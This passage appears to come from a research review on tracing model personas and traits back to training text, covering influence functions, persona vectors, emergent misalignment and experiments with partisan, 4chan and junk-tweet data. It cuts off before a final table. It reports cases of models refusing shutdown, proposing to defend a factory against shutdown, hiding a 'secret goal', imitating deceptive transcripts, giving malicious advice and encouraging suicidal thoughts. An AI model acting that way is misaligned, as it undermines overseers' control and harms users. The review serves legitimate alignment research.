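Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to contradict itself when it has no view at all. A model that always prints "A" will agree that ice is good for burns whenever "agree" comes first and disagree whenever "disagree" does. If the order differs between contexts, its variance between contexts could reach 0.25, far more than the split model's. Testers can catch this by asking every question in both orders. Trhlik and colleagues did so, and their main comparison used only the roughly 80% of trials in which the choice stayed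 the same. Dropping answers also has a drawback, because a model's refusals may be concentrated in the contexts or subjects that matter most.

Questionnaires made for people add another difficulty. A person who rates the world as dangerous may avoid strangers, and psychologists can check whether the rating predicts that behaviour. Nobody has established that the same rating predicts anything similar in a model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a base version of Llama 3.1 scored within the human range on three of the four scales, while its post-trained version scored lower. But a score in the human range can mislead, because a model choosing at random would average 2.5 out of 5, which could also fall within that range for some beliefs. Checking whether the model gives compatible answers to related items would help to rule out random answering.

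A good assistant's answers should vary somewhat with context. A child and a burns nurse need different explanations, and people in Germany and the United States need different emergency numbers. A model writing a persuasive Reddit post may also use an argument it would reject if asked directly. Testers should decide beforehand which parts of an answer must stay the same. For a burn, the tone and detail can change, but the advice to use cool running water should not.

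Inconsistency in a model's views does not by itself show that the corpus caused it. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the effects of context come from pretraining, because they appeared in models of different designs from three countries. But all five models had been through post-training, and the study didn't vary their training data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to post-training as a possible cause of worse answers for less educated users, since human raters may reward replies that confirm their own mistakes. A model could also be following instructions, or giving the answer the user seems to want. Any of these could produce the split model's variance of 0.09. Attributing it to forum threads about ice would require a controlled comparison like the one by Minder and colleagues, using models trained alike except for those threads.

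## Tracing a disposition in a finished model back to its training text

Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, once with a particular set of documents, such as forum threads about ice, and once without it. Most have to work backwards from a finished model's answers. They can search the corpus for the words in an answer, estimate which documents made the answer more likely, or look for documents that produce the same activity inside the model as its bad behaviour does. Because these methods don't change the pretraining corpus, they give weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

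### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a reply from one of the Allen Institute's open models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text in about 4.5 seconds. The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds phrases that the reply shares with the corpus and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how closely they match the conversation.

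An exact match can be misleading. A reply that says "put ice on a burn" would match a hospital leaflet that says "never put ice on a burn". GPT-4o gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance rating of only 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence for it.

The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at finding the source, because each new name interrupts the match. Paraphrased advice about burns would presumably be hard to trace for the same reason. Distrust of doctors would be even harder to trace, since it has no fixed wording.

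### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if a document had slightly more or less weight in training. For a document z and a measurable output f, such as the log-probability of "ice", the formula is

influence of z on f = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The last term, ∇L(z, θ), describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and so which way the document pushes the model. The first, ∇f(θ), describes how the output changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse discounts changes that the rest of the corpus would resist. To estimate the effect of removing one document from a corpus of N, researchers multiply the influence by −1/N.

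The calculation is easy for the earlier example with 70 passages that recommend water and 30 that recommend ice. The model has one parameter, the probability q of "water", which training sets at 0.7. At that point the curvature is 4.76 and the gradient of the loss on an "ice" passage is 3.33, so

influence of one "ice" passage on q = −3.33 / 4.76 = −0.7

Removing one such passage should raise q by 0.7/100, to 0.707. Retraining on the other 99 passages gives 70/99, which is also 0.707. But for removing all 30 "ice" passages, the formula predicts 0.91, and the true answer is 1. Influence functions work best for small changes, whereas questions about personas usually concern a whole class of text.

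In a large model, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a way to do this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they searched the training text for the source of a conversation in which an early Anthropic assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning.

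The results depended strongly on model size. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared only short phrases with the conversation. One was a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the conversation but shared its theme of wanting to survive.

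Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's words in the text they searched, and concluded that the model was imitating this kind of character at an abstract level. They regard the result as only weak evidence against the rival explanation that the model was planning how to preserve itself, because if it had learned to plan from a huge number of documents, none of them would stand out in the ranking.

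The method has several other limits. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and considered only some of the model's parameters. They also calculated influence on the pretrained model, although the replies came from a post-trained assistant. Their scores depended heavily on word order, too. A passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and answer, so a page that says "ice is good for burns" might get a low score for an answer that mentions burns first.

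Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. Besides errors in the approximation, they blame the definition itself, because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. However, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a better result when they checked the method by retraining. Removing the highest-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. (Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a small set of examples.)

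Ruis and colleagues compared the sources of factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning in two models from Cohere. They scored five million pretraining documents for their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

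For reasoning, the influential documents often showed how to solve the same type of problem with different numbers. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with others. Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts. A disposition may be more like a procedure than a fact. If so, thousands of pages could each contribute a little to a model's distrust of doctors, and a search for a single page responsible would fail. This is a guess, since Ruis and colleagues studied only mathematics. They also examined only a sample of the corpus, because ranking all of it for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining. They think the sample could have missed rare documents with a large effect on reasoning, but consider this unlikely.

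### Paperclips and published transcripts

Text about AI offers some of the clearest cases because parts of it are distinctive. A well-known thought experiment describes an AI that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips. When Grosse and colleagues asked their early assistant to plan paperclip production like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent", it proposed defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The training passages that most influenced this answer in the 52-billion-parameter model were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, while one of the top passages for the small model was the word "paper" repeated over and over.

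Marks and colleagues report a similar case in a released model. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening words of its private reasoning themselves, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and then planned to hide this from the user. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the model drew on stories in its training text for a secret that an AI character might plausibly have.

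That probably explains where the paperclips came from, but the researchers' opening words already implied that a secret goal existed, so the answer isn't evidence that Claude had one. As a control, researchers could give the same opening to a human character, such as a hospital receptionist. If only AI characters say they want paperclips, the model has learned to associate that goal with AIs, but the result wouldn't identify the documents it learned this from.

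Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report that accompanied the models, describes an early version that imitated published transcripts of a deceptive AI. This links behavior to training text more closely than the paperclip case does, because it identifies a particular set of documents. But a model may imitate a transcript only in situations that resemble it and behave honestly otherwise. Only experiments that vary the amount of such text in training can show how far its effect spreads.

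### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code framed as educational.

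The educational version suggests that bad code alone isn't enough, as the persona selection model predicts. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program may well be malicious, but someone who writes the same code for a class is probably a teacher.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each set. Every set of wrong answers, but none of the correct ones, made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as expressing an intention to harm or control people or promoting illegal or unethical acts. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked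 for quick ways to make money.

Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, making 25% of them wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment, while for code the wrong share had to reach 75%.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. This had a similar effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. Some of the retrained models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training had strengthened something the model could already represent.

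### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that are each active on only some text. They trained it on the base model's activations to get 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice or insecure code, steered the model with each one, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

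The strongest was one they call the "toxic persona". Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others tested. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), especially those that told the model to play an unrestricted character.

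The researchers also strengthened this feature in the original model without changing anything else. The model's loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, which helps to explain why narrow training would strengthen the feature. A model learning to predict bad advice about burns can reduce its loss by moving towards a toxic character, and it then picks up the character's other habits along with the advice.

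Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature. A model that recommends ice for a burn could therefore be imitating a sarcastic character or one who plays down danger, and these characters would behave differently on other subjects.

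The quotations that Wang and colleagues print come from an open collection of web pages, not from the data they used to train the autoencoder. The quotations illustrate what the feature represents, but they don't show which pages GPT-4o learned it from.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector gives researchers a more direct way to study a trait they have already named. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of the trait and compares two groups of replies:

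v = mean activation in replies that show the trait − mean activation in replies that don't

Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that in their steering experiments, as in those by Wang and colleagues, adding a persona direction caused misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. A researcher could use the same method to make a vector for distrust of doctors. The evil vector also breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. According to Marks and colleagues, these features are active on pretraining text about those subjects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that persona vectors already exist early in pretraining.

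Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined persona vectors with influence functions. They replaced the output f in the influence formula with the model's activation along a trait vector, so that the score estimates how much a training example strengthened the trait. They also showed that a much cheaper score, which Chen and colleagues had used, is a rough approximation of theirs:

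score = v · [activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer]

The score is high when a training answer shows more of the trait than the answer the model would have given anyway. Computing it for 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full method.

In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The trait-based version found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

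Kowal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned small models on sets that were half harmless and half bad, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the "evil" score. Training only on the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. Their full method beat ordinary influence functions throughout, but the scores that took little compute became unreliable when the bad examples looked nothing like evil, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

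In another experiment, training a model on a full set of real conversations written by people raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that scored safest on a persona vector gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

Nobody has fully explained what makes some examples so harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also used influence scores to find bad advice that raised or lowered misalignment after retraining. High-scoring examples tended to be more wrong and more assertive, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list of bad pages for one model may not work for another.

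*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) projected fine-tuned models onto eight persona vectors and found that dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose most. These traits rose more when the training data was more wrong. The same three traits were visible when the base model processed the data before any fine-tuning, so developers might be able to screen text this way. But a page could score high simply because it is wrong, so a high score wouldn't show that the page would make a model dishonest.

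These studies all concern small fine-tuning sets. For larger bodies of text, researchers have mostly traced traits to a stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in its prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used sycophancy vectors to compare two kinds of post-training data. Pairs of better and worse answers, which are often blamed for sycophancy, were not consistently more sycophantic than the example conversations.

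A released model can inherit a general tendency from its base model without inheriting the details. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 30 lines of development, from 10 model families, through 741 checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. In most of these lines, the questions on which the base model deferred to the user were little help in predicting the questions on which the released model would. For example, a base model that defers to a user about ice might become an assistant that defers about vitamins instead.

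### The Assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how the Assistant relates to the other characters a model can play. They told three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, to act as 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked each character the same 240 questions. They then averaged each model's activations for each character and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

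The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and other fantastical figures were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. The models' ordinary replies were very close to the professional end but nearer the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the model's average activation when responding as itself and its average activation across the roles.

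Pushing a model away from the Assistant end of the axis made it more willing to take on other identities, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Some conversations caused a similar drift without steering, particularly those with emotionally vulnerable users or questions about the model's own nature. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced the problem.

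Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical directions in the base version of Google's Gemma, and suggest that these come from the pretraining corpus. But the base model was processing replies that the post-trained model had written, so the result shows that it can represent the differences between these characters but leaves open whether it would produce them itself. Better evidence for a pretraining origin is that steering base models along the axis made them favour helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training may therefore have built the Assistant partly from the people in the corpus who give professional advice.

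### Whether the matching documents taught the trait

Suppose a feature is active on forum threads about home remedies, and increasing its activation makes an assistant recommend ice. The threads and the assistant's answer share a representation, but the model could also have learned it from novels whose characters believe in such remedies, or from medical pages that quote bad advice in order to correct it. Deleting the threads from the training data might therefore have very little effect on the assistant's recommendation.

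Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first found persona features that control emergent misalignment in four open models. Raising one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features. They took the pages from the open Olmo 3 mixture as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training corpora.

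The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many were blog posts or descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases, which supports the ranking.

It did not make the models reliably misaligned. Vetter and colleagues turned pages into pairs of questions and answers, keeping the human authors' content and tone, and trained on the 1,000 most suitable pairs. They also had a model write new pairs based on the same kind of pages. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B, in per cent:

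| Fine-tuning text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice written by a model | 35.0 | 5.4 |
| Human-written pages, tidied up | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| New pairs written by a model from such pages | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The medical set was more than five times as large as the other two, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Training on pairs that a model wrote from randomly chosen pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the subject matter of the selected pages also contributed. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly incoherent or slightly misaligned.

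One interpretation is that pretraining creates the villain and fine-tuning attaches it to the Assistant. A synthetic answer in the Assistant's format could make that connection efficiently, while a page about a villain only teaches the model more about villains. But the high rate of incoherent answers suggests that the human-written pages may also have failed because they made poor replies. Testing bad advice that people wrote in the Assistant's format could separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't rule out a role for villain stories in pretraining, since a feature that forms over trillions of tokens may need far more than 1,000 pages to change. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational, and say that the direct test, adding or removing such pages during pretraining or midtraining, was beyond their computing budget.

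## Experiments that vary opinion, hostility and junk in the training text

Other teams have run smaller versions of the test that Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford. Most train an already trained model further on chosen text and compare it with a copy trained on different text. A few pretrain small models instead. The chosen text may be partisan, hostile, shallow or false.

### What a sound comparison needs

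Suppose a team trains a chatbot further on forum threads about burns and finds that it has become ruder. The threads may be to blame, but even harmless further training can weaken what a model learned in post-training. The team therefore needs a second copy, trained on a control corpus, and the effect of the threads is

effect = (score after threads − score before) − (score after control − score before)

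The score before training cancels out, leaving the difference between the two trained copies. The initial score is still worth reporting because it shows how much the control text alone changed the model.

The control text should differ from the threads only in the property under test, so it should come from the same platform. Encyclopedia articles would be a poor control for rude forum threads because they differ in length, layout, slang and subject as well as politeness. Both copies of the model should train on the same number of tokens and then go through identical post-training.

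Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so the team should repeat each condition with several random seeds (the numbers that set those chance choices). If two runs on the same threads differ by five points, a five-point gap between the threads and the control is very weak evidence that the threads had an effect.

### The politics of corpora and of models

Political opinion is a natural place to look for an effect of training text, because researchers can measure it in both the corpus and the model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six collections. They had two mid-sized language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The table gives percentages of documents:

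| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 pairs of answers | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Most documents have no political slant, and left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

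Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models trained on them on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue they calculated the corpus's stance as

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings. The stances of models and corpora correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for Olmo's base model and its pretraining text. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

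These correlations are high, but nobody changed a corpus to test whether the model's opinions would change, and Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative. Each correlation also uses only eight data points, one per issue. The pretraining corpora are also very similar, with stances that correlate at 0.96 on average. If two corpora correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates at 0.92 with one of them, it must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other. Falcon's opinions would therefore probably match the Pile's fairly well even though Falcon never trained on it. A common cause, such as the prevailing opinions of people who write in English online, could produce the same pattern.

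### Changing the politics of the text

In an early experiment that varied the training text, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit. They made six corpora of similar size and removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then trained two old models further on each corpus, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the second of which predicts missing words in a sentence.

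They scored the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on social and economic scales from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they gave it a sentence with a gap, "I ___ with this statement", and compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "disagree".

The models generally moved toward the political leaning of their new text. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news text by 0.64. Training on more text and for more passes didn't push the model to the ends of the scale.

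The politics of the text also affected how the models performed practical tasks. Versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, though the differences were under two points. They were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient about misinformation from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern.

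Feng and colleagues took their centrist control corpus from the same platform, Reddit, but from communities that don't discuss politics, so it differed in subject as well as opinion. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues matched the subjects much more closely in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). They trained copies of two Qwen models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model.

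The researchers tested how models responded to users' arguments rather than asking for the models' own opinions. Simulated users with different political outlooks argued with a model for five turns about statements from the Political Compass, while other models judged whether it accepted their arguments. Before the extra training, four models from the Qwen and Llama families were more receptive to left-wing users, even when users on both sides defended the same position. When users defended a conservative position, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 37.0% of the time by the last turn, compared with 10.8% for radical right-wing users.

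The table gives the advantage of left-wing over right-wing users after the extra training, in percentage points:

| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

So encyclopedia articles changed how a model treated people in a debate. The model could have taken on the persona of an author who sympathises with right-wing speakers. But it could also have learned to accept more right-wing claims, which would produce much the same behaviour because left-wing and right-wing users gave different reasons for the same position. The two encyclopedias also differ in their authors, style and cited sources, so their politics may not account for the whole effect.

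### Beliefs that the text never states

Many people who distrust doctors never say so in writing, but their reactions to a prescription or a cancelled appointment show it. If a model can learn the distrust from those reactions alone, an audit of the training text that counts only explicit opinions will miss some of what the model learns.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with beliefs about oneself. They had GPT-4o write short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or one of the three opposites. There were about 343 replies for each belief, all to the same prompts, and at most 1.2% of them contained words that name a belief. The researchers then trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on each set of replies.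 They used adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed.

Each test item offered six replies, one for each belief. The test included 60 items of types the training hadn't covered, such as how a person copes, what they remember and how they explain events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time.

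In three of the models, Wu and colleagues also trained adapters on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These replies alone raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, so without this control the researchers would have greatly overestimated the effect of the "worthy" replies. In each model, adapters trained on a belief still chose that belief more often than the neutral adapters did, in all 18 combinations of belief and random seed.

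The gloomy or cheerful tone of the training text explains only part of the result. The trained belief made up 46 to 52% of choices among beliefs with the same tone. If tone were the only cause, that share would have been 33%, because a model trained on "incapable", for example, would have chosen the three negative beliefs about equally often. "Unlovable" was the exception, because training on it increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable" itself.

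The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" replies were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on "capable" ones. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, both kinds of model answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

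This is some of the best evidence that training text can teach a persona, because the adapters picked up several habits that go together from text that contained only one of them. The effect also differs from emergent misalignment, since the adapters gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the questions used to test for it. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning already trained assistants on a few hundred synthetic replies, and each adapter learned from one imaginary person.

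Two further results are relevant to real web text, most of which isn't written as the Assistant's own reply. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences to Llama-3.1-8B as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the shift fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points. It fell to 11.2 when they presented the sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. Mixing in replies expressing a second belief weakened the first more than mixing in neutral replies did. In a corpus with millions of authors, opposing beliefs might therefore partly cancel out unless something in the text distinguishes their authors.

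### Hostile text and control over hostility

Developers usually try to remove hostile text before pretraining, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added it in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained Olmo models of about a billion parameters on mixtures of Google's cleaned C4 corpus and posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

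To measure toxicity, they had the models continue prompts from two collections, one of them ToxiGen, which includes hostile text about minority groups. An automatic tool scored the continuations from 0 to 100. With no later correction, more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by changing the output of 30 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. The table compares ToxiGen scores, with the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of general damage:

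| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so the fairest comparison is between settings with a similar loss. Loss was about 2.9 for both the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, but the 4chan model's toxicity score was 8.2 and the clean model's was 19.8. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. With more 4chan text it rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

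The explanation that Li and colleagues propose starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v has length one, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from toxicity would also move it 8 units away from informality, which could worsen its replies in casual conversation. With an overlap of 0.2, the same steering would move it only 2 units away from informality. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it.

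The evidence from the larger models fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Toxicity probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one, with larger gains at a few attention heads. But that comparison doesn't include the 10% mixture, where steering worked best. Better separation alone also can't explain why steering became less effective above 10%.

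In terms of the mixture formula, a model trained on little hostile text may barely distinguish trolls from other casual writers. Training on more 4chan text would give the troll a larger share of the mixture, but would also make trolls easier for the model to distinguish. If so, the text that strengthens an unwanted persona could also help developers suppress it.

How much the 4chan text helped depended on the method of correction. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan text. Training on example conversations gave scores of 39.3 and 37.6, so the 4chan text hardly helped. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be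 due to chance.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan text, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. This design rules out harm caused by losing clean text, but the benefits could have come from hostility, forum language or more training. The experiment has no control from a similar platform. Adding the same number of tokens from a civil forum would help to separate these explanations.

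### Short, popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested text that is written or selected to catch attention. They took a million public tweets and classed as junk those with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no likes, retweets, replies or quotes. They trained four small assistants on 1.22 million tokens of junk, control tweets or a mixture, then gave every model the same short round of instruction training.

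This meets several of the conditions for a sound comparison. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. "Science" is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, and "long documents" tests how well the model finds and combines information in long text. "Risk" measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests, and "psychopathy" comes from a multiple-choice personality test. All scores run from 0 to 100.

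| Junk share of the tweets | Science | Long documents | Risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

The science scores fall steadily as the share of junk rises, from 72.1 to 57.2. This dose response is good evidence that the junk tweets caused the decline. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar but smaller decline, from 88.0 to 83.5.

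The psychopathy scores are much harder to interpret. The score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk tweets, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. Only the remaining 36 points, about half of the rise, can be due to the difference between the two kinds of tweet. The score also didn't rise steadily with the proportion of junk, since the model trained on half junk scored lower than the one trained on no junk.

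Qwen 2.5 7B didn't show the pattern either. Its psychopathy score was 0.5 with no tweets, 0.3 after the control tweets and 1.1 after junk. Xing and colleagues report that junk raised psychopathy, narcissism and machiavellianism on average across their four models, but with so few models, one that reacts strongly can change the average a lot.

A second definition of junk gave weaker results. GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content, marking conspiracy theories, clickbait and empty boasting as junk, and agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample. Llama's science score was 76.6 after training on only high-quality tweets, 77.6 when 80% of the tweets were junk, and 67.7 when all of them were. Its psychopathy scores for the same three mixes were 25.8, 9.3 and 46.1. These jumps suggest that personality scores may vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the tweets.

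The model trained on junk may have done worse in science mainly because very short posts taught it to be brief, rather than because its personality changed. It gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers. Its score was 14.9 points below the control's when the test asked for reasoning, but only 4.6 points below when it didn't. The decline was still hard to reverse, since the model remained 17.3 points below the original on science after ten times as much instruction training.

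Length isn't the whole explanation, however. The main comparison varied length and popularity together, so Xing and colleagues also varied them one at a time. The table shows how Llama's scores changed, in points, from control tweets to junk tweets:

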